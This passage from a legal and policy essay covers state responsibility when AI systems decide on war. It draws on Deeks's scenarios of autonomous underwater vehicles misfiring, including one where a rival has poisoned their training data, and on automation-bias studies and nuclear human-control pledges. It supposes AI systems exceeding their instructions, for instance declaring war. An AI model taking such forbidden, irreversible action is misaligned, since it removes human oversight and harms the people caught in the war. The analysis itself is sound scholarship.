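Commercial lawyers already deal with a version of this problem, because companies let software make and accept offers. In 2024 the UN's trade-law commission adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national statutes that addresses it (UNCITRAL, 2025). If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise the law attributes an action to whoever uses the system to perform it, and the user cannot disown the action merely because it was unexpected. The lack of human review is not by itself a reason to deny the action legal effect.

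The commentary treats automated systems as tools with no will of their own and avoids calling their outputs "decisions". The user is still bound by the output, unlike the tax office in the Australian case. Under the same rule, a government could not disown declarations that did not suit it.

An optional article softens the rule. The recipient of an output may not rely on it if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the recipient knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If two friendly governments are negotiating over fish and one receives a declaration of war from the other's system, it ought to suspect an error and telephone the other government before doing anything else.

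But this exception would give the least protection during a crisis, when it was most needed. A declaration of war is not surprising then, so the recipient has no particular reason to suspect a fault. A state that had given its system the power to declare war would also struggle to show that it could not reasonably have expected a declaration.

The Model Law has no force between states, but its provision for an agreed procedure seems worth copying. Two rivals could agree that neither would treat a declaration of war as genuine until a named human had confirmed it over a secure line. This would not stop a system from opening fire without a declaration, but it would reduce the risk of a state acting on a false one.

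### Attribution when the machine exceeds its instructions

Even if the declaration binds nobody, the state may be responsible for the war. *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001, contains the relevant articles, and lawyers generally take them to reflect customary law. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, even if its own law permitted the conduct.

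Under Article 4, the conduct of every state organ is the conduct of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. Ministries, courts, armies and village police are all state organs. Article 5 adds bodies that are not organs but have legal power to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that runs a prison. Under Article 7, if an organ or an empowered body acts in its official capacity, its conduct is the state's even when it exceeds its authority or disobeys its instructions.

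No state appears to have made software an organ, and it probably does not need to. When a navy's missile flies off course, the missile's legal status does not matter, because the navy fired it and the navy is an organ. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) applies much the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, arguing that the state remains responsible because a commander had to authorise their use.

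This argument is weaker under full diplomatic automation, because no official authorises the particular war. The last relevant human act might be switching the system on, years earlier and under another government. A lawyer for the injured state could still argue that the ministry was conducting foreign policy through the system every day it kept the system running. Or she could argue that the system is an "entity" with governmental authority, so that Article 7 applies directly. The articles do not define "entity", and their drafters were surely not thinking of AI systems, but it would be strange if a state could avoid responsibility by giving a machine more power than it gives its generals.

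The 1929 decision of a French-Mexican claims commission in the *Caire* case suggests how an international tribunal might approach a system that acted against its instructions. Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire. When he did not pay, they took him to the local barracks and shot him. They had no orders to do any of this. The commission still held Mexico responsible, because the men had acted under cover of their status as officers and had used means which that status gave them.

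This reasoning would apply even more clearly to a diplomatic system that declared war contrary to its instructions than it did to the officers. A soldier who robs a shop on leave acts as a private individual, and tribunals sometimes struggle to separate such cases from official misconduct. A diplomatic system never acts privately, because it sends every message through the access its state has given it.

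A state's best chance of avoiding responsibility may lie in Article 8, which covers people who are not part of the state but act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Article 7 does not extend to them, so if they go beyond what the state told them to do, the state is generally not responsible for the excess. The United States benefited from this limit in *Nicaragua* (1986). It had financed and supplied the contra rebels, but the International Court of Justice would not attribute all their abuses to it without proof that it had effective control of the operations concerned. A government that rented its diplomatic system from a company might likewise argue that the company was a contractor and that the war resulted from the contractor exceeding its instructions.

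This would probably fail. A company legally empowered to run a state's foreign policy would fall under Article 5, so Article 7 would apply to it. If the arrangement were secret and had no basis in law, the injured state could rely on the 2007 judgment in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, in which the Court accepted that a body with no official status may count as an organ if it depends completely on the state and is merely its instrument. Software that holds a ministry's passwords and works towards its goals comes close to that description, though a company with other customers does not.

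### Deeks's three failures

Attribution makes the war the state's act, but the act is wrongful only if it breaches the law, so lawful self-defence is not wrongful. The difficult cases are those in which a system responds to an attack that never happened. Ashley Deeks has worked through three of them, all involving armed autonomous underwater vehicles that patrol and can fire without human approval.

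In the flawed-system case, State A tests its vehicles in the normal way before sending them to sea. Two of State B's warships then pass peacefully through A's territorial waters, as the law of the sea allows. The vehicles misclassify the passage as an imminent attack and sink both ships. The fault could lie in the training data, the tests, an oversensitive threshold or a deployment the vehicles were not suited to, and A's engineers may never find out which.

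In the poisoned-system case, State B has corrupted the data A used to train its vehicles. The vehicles mistake a cruise ship from a third country, C, carrying a thousand passengers, for a warship about to attack, and fire missiles at the ship and at a naval operations centre on C's territory. B knew that something like this might happen but did not necessarily want it to.

Nothing malfunctions in the competitive case. A's vehicles approach B's just outside A's territorial waters and use active sonar to examine them. B's vehicles jam the sonar, as they were trained to do. A's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. B's vehicles treat any shot in their direction as an attack, so they sink A's. Each state had tested its own system, but neither had expected it to meet another one.

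Deeks found almost nothing written on how careful a state must be before it lets such systems use force. She tentatively proposes that the state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. A reasonable state would train the system on enough good data, test it under realistic conditions, review whether it could comply with the laws of war, and make sure that it used force only when necessary and in proportion. Before deployment, she would add very high confidence in the system's performance, attempts by friendly hackers to break it, and trials against a rival system. If governments think reasonableness doesn't require this much, she suggests that they adopt a stricter standard of "abundance of caution".

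The choice of standard could decide the flawed-system case. Under ordinary reasonableness, A may have committed no wrong if it can show that it prepared properly, and Deeks puts the burden of proof on A. If the standard includes the additional checks, she doubts that A could meet that burden, because the checks should have caught the fault. That seems too optimistic about the checks. As *AI and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* points out, systems trained on poor data can behave unexpectedly in new environments, including some that no tester thought of, so a state might do everything on her list and still sink the ships.

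In the poisoned-system case, A's responsibility depends largely on when B corrupted the data. If B did so before A's tests, A is probably responsible, since reasonable security should have kept B out and reasonable tests should have revealed the damage. If B broke in after the tests, despite good security, A could claim that it had met the standard. A might also plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made compliance impossible. Deeks notes that some lawyers would reject this plea because a state that deploys such systems should expect interference. Article 26 also prevents *force majeure* from excusing a breach of a peremptory norm, so the plea may be unavailable if O'Connell's view of the prohibition on force is right.

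B's legal position depends on what it could foresee. If it could foresee that A's vehicles might fire on another state, there is a good argument that it caused an unlawful use of force against C. Otherwise it has probably committed only the lesser wrong of intervening in A's affairs. Deeks considers whether B "coerced" A, which would make B responsible for A's act, but she thinks B has instead hijacked the system and taken it out of A's control. A similar attack on a diplomatic system might be an efficient way to start a war between two rivals, and C's government would have to work out who was behind it while its sailors still needed rescue. Deeks therefore wants A to contact C at once and perhaps share forensic evidence.

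In the competitive case, she thinks both states acted unreasonably because they failed to foresee the encounter. In 2015 such an encounter might have been rare enough to count as *force majeure*, but navies now use so many underwater vehicles that they should expect it. Her standard therefore becomes stricter as the technology spreads. It also gives each state a reason to learn how its rivals' systems behave, which the rivals will try to keep secret.

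### Whether an honest mistake excuses the war

Deeks's standard matters only if a mistake can excuse a state, and lawyers disagree about whether it can. Read strictly, Article 51 of the UN Charter does not protect a state that used force when there was no armed attack, however careful the state had been.

The International Court of Justice leaned towards this view in *Oil Platforms* (2003). The United States had destroyed Iranian platforms in the Gulf after a series of incidents, including one in 1988 in which a mine damaged an American frigate. It asked the Court to allow it some discretion in judging what its security required. The Court refused, and found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The claim of self-defence failed, although nobody had shown that the United States was insincere.

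State practice partly supports a softer rule. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard, because its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for such a mistake. Deeks, relying on research by the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan and several other states seemed to agree. The United States later paid the families without admitting liability. The mistake was human, since the ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing while members of the crew reported it descending.

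In January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 near Tehran, apparently mistaking it for an incoming missile, and killed 176 people. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) uses the disaster to compare possible rules, including one that excuses the state for any honest mistake and one that also requires the mistake to be reasonable. An honesty test would be nearly useless for machines, because a government will almost always honestly believe its system's output, and the less its officials understand the system, the more easily they can meet the test.

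A test of reasonableness is better, but automation changes what the tribunal has to assess. For a human crew, it asks what a sensible officer would have believed at the time, but when the system is automated there is no officer's belief to assess, so it has to ask whether the state was sensible to trust the system when it deployed it. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that AI's opacity strengthens an existing trend away from intentions and towards effects, since nobody may be able to establish a mental state. If so, mistake should become harder to plead.

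Milanovic tentatively suggests excusing an honest and objectively reasonable mistake only in on-the-spot reactions that left no time for deliberation. This fits automated self-defence poorly, because although the machine has to react immediately, its government had months or years to decide what would make it fire. A supporter of such systems could answer that the speed of the attack, not the software, leaves no time to deliberate. That is a fair point about missiles, but a much weaker one about a diplomatic system that concludes over several weeks that war would be useful, and a mistake about whether war is useful has never been a defence anyway.

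Whether a mistake counts as a justification or an excuse also matters. Vidmar, writing on defences in the law on force, separates justifications, which make an act lawful, from excuses, and points out that international law has no central court with compulsory jurisdiction to consider excuses case by case. If A's mistake justified its attack, the attack on B's warships would have been lawful, and it is hard to see what right they would have had to fire back. If the mistake were only an excuse, B could defend itself while A escaped condemnation. A might still owe compensation. Article 27 leaves open compensation for material loss even when a circumstance such as *force majeure* removes the wrongfulness of an act. The same arrangement would be sensible for reasonable mistakes, since whoever chooses to deploy the machine should pay for its errors.

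### Necessity and proportionality

Even if the system is right about the danger, self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary if nothing less would deal with the attack, and is usually considered proportionate if it is no greater than ending the attack requires. Neither condition specifies who has to make the finding. A system that shoots down an incoming missile over the sea easily meets both.

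Problems arise when the system has to predict attacks. A warning system might flag 99% of real attacks and raise a false alarm on 1% of quiet days. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in ten thousand, a million such days would bring about 100 attacks, of which the system would flag 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean roughly a 1% chance of attack. In a severe crisis, when the daily chance of attack might be one in ten, an alarm from the same system would mean a chance of about 92%.

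The software and its test results are the same in both cases. The difference comes from the estimate of how likely war was before the alarm, which is a political judgement that somebody has to make. A state that defended its strike by citing a 99% detection rate would prove almost nothing. No rule of law sets the probability at which force becomes necessary, and a court that found the evidence in *Oil Platforms* merely "highly suggestive" might not accept 92%.

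Deeks and colleagues think such systems could improve decisions. A state that fears an attack could use them to estimate how much damage it would suffer by waiting, how much it would cause by striking needlessly, and how much the enemy would inflict in return. Health services routinely make such comparisons, but Deeks and colleagues doubt that leaders considering war do so as carefully. The estimates would be useful, but they do not amount to a finding of necessity. A strike could minimise the expected damage and still be unlawful because a concession over a disputed island would have prevented the attack. In full diplomatic automation, the system that certified that peaceful means had failed would also have conducted the negotiations.

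Forecasts of more distant dangers have fared badly as grounds for using force. Israel justified its 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor as anticipatory self-defence, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, as the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* recounts. A better forecast might have persuaded some governments, but the objection that no attack was imminent would still have applied.

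A system with a broad goal would have difficulty keeping its use of force proportionate. In 2005, the International Court of Justice rejected Uganda's claim that it had fought in the DRC in self-defence. It added that seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from the border did not seem proportionate to the cross-border raids Uganda complained of. A system told to improve national security might well try to seize such airports. Its designers would have to make it stop once the attack it was responding to was over, even when continuing looked advantageous.

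### What states have paid

If the use of force was unlawful, Article 31 requires the state to make full reparation for the injury. It must restore the earlier situation where possible, pay for losses that remain, and give "satisfaction", such as an apology, for whatever money cannot repair. Under Article 30, the state must also stop the wrongful act and, if circumstances require, guarantee that it will not happen again. A machine might make this guarantee easier to give, because an injured state could reasonably demand that its opponent switch the system off but could hardly demand that it replace its president. The injured state would find it harder to check that the system stayed off.

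Iraq paid the largest modern compensation bill. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council declared it liable for all direct losses and in 1991 set up the UN Compensation Commission to process the claims. Governments submitted about 2.7 million claims, totalling $352.5 billion, on behalf of individuals, companies and themselves. The commission awarded $52.4 billion to around 1.5 million claimants, paid from a share of Iraq's oil revenue. Iraq made the last payment in January 2022, more than fifteen years after it had executed Saddam Hussein, who ordered the invasion. Many of the Iraqis who bore the cost were born after the invasion.

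Congo's recovery from Uganda was much smaller. The DRC asked for more than $11 billion. In February 2022, more than sixteen years after finding that Uganda had used force unlawfully, the International Court of Justice awarded it $325 million: $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for damage to property and $60 million for looted natural resources. The sum was modest partly because records of the deaths and destruction were poor. A diplomatic system might keep excellent logs of its own reasoning, but these would not help victims prove their losses.

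Rwanda also had troops in the Congo but paid nothing, because unlike Uganda it had not accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance. In the case about its justice minister's statement, the Court held that even an alleged breach of a peremptory norm could not replace a state's consent, so it never ruled on what Rwanda's army had done. The Security Council can impose a compensation scheme without consent, as it did on Iraq after its defeat, but any of the five permanent members can veto one. Several of the states most likely to build a Level 5 system are permanent members, so the states whose machines could do the most damage may be the hardest to make pay for it.

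The law of reparation does not require a state to identify who chose the war, and even an apology comes from the state. Yoweri Museveni was Uganda's president both when its troops fought in the Congo and when the Court made its award, and the money came from the Ugandan treasury. A government whose machine had started a war could pay a similar award without disclosing that a machine had made the decision.

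## What counts as a human decision for war, and which rules require one

A state owes the same reparation whether a person or a machine decided to go to war, and American courts might accept a president's approval of a machine's advice no matter how quickly he gave it. But several governments have promised that humans will decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The value of that promise depends on what counts as a human decision.

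The usual phrase is "human in the loop", which Erskine and Miller define as requiring a human to instigate any action. A person therefore has to act before a missile is launched, but the definition sets no standard for that person's choice. The official alternatives are vaguer. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and British policy refers to "meaningful human control". Lushenko (2026) complains in *AI, trust, and the war room* that people often use these two phrases interchangeably and that it is unclear how to measure either.

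### Five conditions

A human decision for war can be split into five conditions that can fail separately. A leader decides on a war if she has enough information about the situation, enough time to weigh it, an understanding of what she is choosing, and a real power to refuse, and if others can identify her afterwards as the person who chose.

A leader can have plenty of time to decide and still be misinformed. Suppose a prime minister has a month to think, but every report she reads has passed through the system that is recommending war. If the system has misread the rival's troop movements, she has no way to discover the mistake from those reports, however carefully she reasons. She needs at least one source that the system has not filtered, such as an ambassador who can go and ask.

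The time a leader needs depends on the question and on how well the leader has prepared for it. A few minutes may be enough to judge whether a radar is faulty, but not to judge for the first time whether a disputed island is worth a war.

Understanding requires the leader to know that approving "option B" will start a war, and to know how the system advising her tends to go wrong. A fair test of her understanding of the system is whether she knows what its testers tried it on, how often it has been wrong and what evidence would change its advice. Some writers set a much higher bar. Erskine and Miller quote Leins and Kaspersen's claim that no single human has the capacity to understand and oversee complex AI systems. But if a decision required full understanding of the adviser, no modern leader would have decided anything, since none of them fully understood the intelligence services that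 advised them.

A leader's power to refuse a war is real only if refusing can prevent the war and a normal leader could withstand the consequences. If the AI system has already moved the fleet and told the rival that war is coming, the leader can still say no, but her refusal may not prevent the war.

The need for an identifiable person is the easiest condition to overlook. The US intelligence community has 18 organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect many of them to build their own AI systems, so a president might face several "loops" with conflicting advice. If one official approves a threat assessment, another approves a list of options and a third approves the ships' orders, each might be careful and well informed, yet none would have chosen war. A cabinet or parliament can avoid this problem by holding a recorded vote.

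### Petrov's judgement

Stanislav Petrov met all five conditions in 1983, although he was answering a much smaller question. He was the duty officer at a Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September, when the computers reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. They rated the alarm as highly reliable, but Petrov told his superiors it was false. He thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the satellite system was new and had faults, and radar operators had seen nothing. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

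He later said that the rules required him to rely on the computer's readings, and that he was never certain he was right and put the odds at about even. He had only minutes, but the question was narrow and he was trained to answer it.

Petrov was not deciding on war, because he had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows what the Soviet leadership would have done if he had reported the alarm as real. His case is also famous because he correctly doubted a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the *Vincennes* as a contrasting case, in which the crew doubted accurate information from a machine.

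### Four weaker forms of control

A government could describe any of the arrangements below Petrov's in this table as human control.

| Case | Information | Time | Understanding | Power to refuse | Identifiable person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov judges an alarm | Yes | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A leader approves a recommendation in one minute | Only with other sources | Only if she weighed the question earlier | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
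| A leader signed a rule years earlier | Not about this attack | Yes | Of the rule | Gone when it matters | Yes |
| A leader can only veto | If someone alerts her | If the deadline allows | If someone alerts her | Until the deadline | Only if she knew and let it happen |
| A leader can only switch the system off | Often too late | Rarely | Of the system in general | Only by losing the whole system | Not for this war |

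A leader who approves a recommendation for war in one minute may still have made the decision herself. A president may have spent three weeks arguing with her cabinet about whether to strike if a rival's fleet enters a certain strait. When the software reports that the fleet has entered it, a minute is long enough because she has already deliberated. If she first learns of the crisis from the recommendation, the system has in effect chosen the war and she has only formally approved it.

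Some military decisions already move at something like this speed. Kahn and colleagues cite press reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Those commanders were choosing targets in a war that President Trump had already begun. In Gaza, Israel used software called Lavender to search for suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that its operators had only seconds to judge each strike were probably wrong. In their view, the important factor was the level of confidence that commanders had agreed beforehand to accept.

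Setting such a threshold means deciding by rule, as Eisenhower did when he predelegated authority to use nuclear weapons. The leader who signs a rule can take months over it and consult widely, but she cannot know about the attack that eventually triggers it, and by then she may be out of office or dead. As with a statute that names a machine, this matters fairly little if the trigger is a plain fact, such as a missile hitting the capital. If the trigger is the system's own judgement, the system decides on the war. A legislature could make such rules lapse every few months unless the current leader renewed them. Each rule would then have the approval of a leader still in office, although after many renewals she might well approve it with little thought.

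Military writers use "human on the loop" for a supervisor who can intervene but whose approval is not required. Suppose a system will send an ultimatum in one hour unless the prime minister objects. If she reads the draft, thinks about it and lets the hour pass, she has decided as fully as if she had signed it. If she is on a plane with a broken phone, nobody has decided, but the system's log would show no objection in both cases.

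Parliaments, too, often have little more than a veto over war, since the government proposes and members vote yes or no. But a parliament that fails to meet has authorised nothing. The prime minister's system could work the same way, with the ultimatum lapsing unless she approves it. This might delay the message by a few hours, which a state can nearly always accept in diplomacy, even if not in missile defence. She still could not make the system offer a concession instead.

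The off switch is the weakest of these controls. To refuse one war, the leader would have to shut down all of her state's diplomacy during a crisis, perhaps while the same system was negotiating a ceasefire elsewhere. Few leaders would do that on a suspicion. The switch also cannot recall a declaration that the rival has already received, though it could still stop the system from making things worse.

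### How readily people defer

Of these arrangements, governments are most likely to adopt quick approval, because it requires no change in the law. Its danger depends partly on how often people accept bad advice from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. They ran the survey in 2022 and published the results in a journal in 2024. Participants had to tell from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden.

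In most rounds, participants gave a first answer, received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and its advice was randomly right or wrong. Automation bias here means switching to a wrong answer because the machine recommended it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting the machine's correct advice.

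Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little were the most inclined to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Very few participants knew much, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly. A head of government who has used chatbots for a year or two may well be among those most inclined to trust AI too much.

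In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice for themselves, the survey respondents switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of the cases where the AI contradicted their first answer, and the cadets did so in 3.9%.

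Those percentages understate deference, because the AI was right in many of the disagreements. Looking only at rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated that members of the public wrongly deferred 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. Both groups made the opposite error much more often, keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice from the AI in about 45% of the disagreements.

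Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI probably helped the cadets, though they say they cannot prove it. The gap could also have arisen because the cadets took the test three years later, when AI tools were far more familiar, or because they were better at the task (77% correct in practice, against 52% for the public) and so had more reason to trust their own judgement. The second explanation is less likely to account for the whole gap, because the analysis adjusts for practice scores. Encouragingly, the cadets treated advice fairly sensibly. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as well tested, and hardly cared whether it was a person or a machine.

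The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert. In a crisis, these might be the worse kind of error. If a system failed to flag a conciliatory speech by the rival's foreign minister, the president would have nothing to reject. Accuracy may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. On that evidence, a leader would be more likely to trust a false warning from a system that had been right for ten years than from an erratic one.

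In October 2023, Lushenko ran an experiment with more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the armed forces will draw future generals and admirals. He asked them to imagine the US Army adopting a new AI technology in a large war against a peer adversary. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology, which differed at random in features such as purpose, precision, civilian casualties, regulation and autonomy. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

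Average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a human. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.47 for those that killed the most civilians. International regulation raised trust compared with no regulation, but whether China or Russia also used the technology made no clear difference.

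Lushenko reads the results as evidence that officers do not defer to machines uncritically, but the results only partly support this reading. A score of 0.59 is above the midpoint, so on average the officers leaned towards trusting even full autonomy. The survey also asked about a hypothetical technology, and people who express caution in a survey may behave differently in a real emergency. His scenario was closer to choosing equipment for a war than to deciding whether to go to war. He argues that the attitudes probably carry over to strategic decisions, but invites other researchers to test this with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

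None of these experiments tested a decision for war by someone with the power to make it. They do suggest that trained people can resist bad advice fairly well when they have the means to check it. A cadet can compare a tail fin with the picture in a guide, but a president has no similar reference for judging whether a war is wise, and usually has no officer's training either. The political declaration on military AI urges states to train the personnel who use or approve such systems to guard against automation bias. That could include a head of government, though her advisers would probably be reluctant to tell her so.

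### The nuclear pledges and resolution 80/23

The clearest promises that humans will decide concern nuclear weapons. In its 2024 planning guidance, quoted by Erskine and Miller, the US Defense Department promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have adopted very similar wording. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was not a treaty, and Biden left office two months later. Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision for its president but does not mention AI, so it is a weaker commitment than the others.

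A year after Biden and Xi met, most of the world's governments tried to turn these promises into a general standard. In UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), they demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution, which is not legally binding, also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

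The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Britain, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

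Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarise the reasons these governments gave. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command systems. They were right about the text, whose preamble mentions AI's benefits only for disarmament and related work such as verification. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the issue among themselves before the Assembly took it up. Pakistan said it abstained because the text left out other risks involving AI and nuclear weapons and ignored differences in how states run their command systems.

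The Biden–Xi understanding covers one decision, whereas the resolution covers whole systems, including the sensors and communications that feed that decision. Nuclear-armed states are already interested in using AI in those supporting systems, so a government could vote against the resolution without wanting a machine to launch its missiles. For Russia, a demand for oversight of whole systems would presumably also extend to Perimeter, its partly automatic retaliation system.

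The states also disagreed about who should write the rule. A government can word its own pledge and quietly drop it later, whereas the resolution asks for published policies and puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear-armed states wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Its delegation said the text risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology".

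These motives explain the votes better than any secret plan to automate nuclear launches, which would be hard to reconcile with repeated promises by three of the four governments not to do this. But the motives are not very reassuring, because a state that means its pledge gives up little by accepting the same words from the Assembly.

The resolution's wording would not constrain a state much in any case. In the preamble, the UN General Assembly expressed concern about shorter response times and automation bias, but the operative paragraphs set no minimum time and do not define control or oversight. A president who approved a nuclear strike after one minute, relying only on a system's advice, would comply with the resolution and with every national pledge. A general with only a veto could arguably provide "oversight" as well.

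The broader resolution led to a meeting in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, the first under UN auspices on AI in the military domain as a whole. The United States did not attend. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to exclude it from decisions to kill. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and the participants reached no consensus beyond a general wish to keep talking. Many participants insisted that humans must make nuclear decisions.

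### The American defence bill

Congress has come closer to passing a binding rule. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence act for fiscal 2027. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023.

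The scope of the ban is less clear. It might prevent a president from relying on an AI warning system when deciding whether to launch, or it might only stop the AI from making the decision itself. The committee probably intended the narrower meaning, because it left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill eight days earlier.

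The committee went into more detail about human judgement for autonomous weapons. Systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, revert to manual control if something failed, give operators adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. These requirements partly secure information, a power to refuse and perhaps an identifiable person. As *Arms Control Today* describes them, they do not guarantee the operator any minimum time to think. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

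None of this was law at the start of December 2026. The House passed its version of the act by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Negotiations over the final text were still under way on 28 November, according to Huber's newspaper column of that date, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the act's future uncertain. If the outgoing Congress does not pass the act, the next one will have to start again.

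The Pentagon wants to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

### The rest of the decision to fight

All of these rules and proposals are about nuclear weapons or the conduct of war. None of them would stop a government from letting software decide to impose a blockade, launch a conventional missile strike or declare war. Erskine and Miller call this a regulatory blind spot.

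They give several reasons for it. Software that advises a cabinet does not look like a weapon, and the same language model can summarise a trade dispute or assess a rival's intentions. Diplomats who want to prevent harm therefore concentrate on the systems most directly involved in killing. Governments also deliberate about war in secret and are unlikely to welcome outside limits on how they do so. The danger is still partly hypothetical, which makes it easy to put off dealing with it.

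The record since 2024 mostly supports them. In December 2024, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, specifically in areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, and he reported in June 2025. When governments met in Geneva a year later, they spent most of their time on conventional military operations, judging by Klare's account, although the request could have led to talks about the decision to go to war. The decision-support systems Klare mentions recommend courses of action to combat commanders.

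"Blind spot" is still slightly misleading, because the UN Charter and the rules on attribution already cover the resort to force, whoever or whatever chose it. But international law has never had much of a rule about how a state must reach that decision, even when humans make it. It allows a king to choose war alone and without careful thought, provided that the war is otherwise lawful. Lawyers could ignore this omission as long as every possible decider was a person who feared dying and had some sense of what other people would think.

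A stronger reason to worry about the omission is that it undermines the nuclear pledges. Two nuclear-armed states are most likely to reach the point of using their nuclear weapons through a conventional war that one of them is losing. If an AI system had started that war, a human would still make the nuclear decision, as every pledge requires, but in a situation the system had created, with cities already under attack and very little time to decide.

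States could extend the nuclear pledge to any first use of armed force against another state. Each could promise that a named person will approve any such use, and that silence will never count as approval. They would need an exception for shooting down incoming missiles, and probably one for blocking cyber attacks without striking back. Like the nuclear pledges, this promise would be difficult for other states to verify. A bigger obstacle is that some governments may not want to make it, because they believe that waiting for a person to approve each response would be too slow, or that a rival will doubt the person would approve one at all.

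## The case for delegation: speed and credible threats

The two best strategic arguments for letting a machine begin a war are that a person might respond too slowly and that a rival might expect her to back down. Strategists developed both arguments for nuclear retaliation, where they are strongest, so a fair test has to start there before asking whether they apply to other wars.

### Too little time

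Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, suggested that the United States may need an AI system that detects a nuclear attack, picks a response from options the president has already approved, and orders it. They argued that attacks now arrive faster, so a machine could respond in time when people might not be able to detect an attack, decide and send orders. In their view, a state that responds too late may be unable to retaliate at all, and a rival who knows this may be tempted to strike.

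The case for delegation is partly right that leaders now have less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, while a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched missile about 15. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes. Their follow-up in War on the Rocks, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, cites an estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the warning, review his options and decide. He would have to do this while hurrying to a bunker or an aircraft, and without practice, because presidents don't take part in the exercises.

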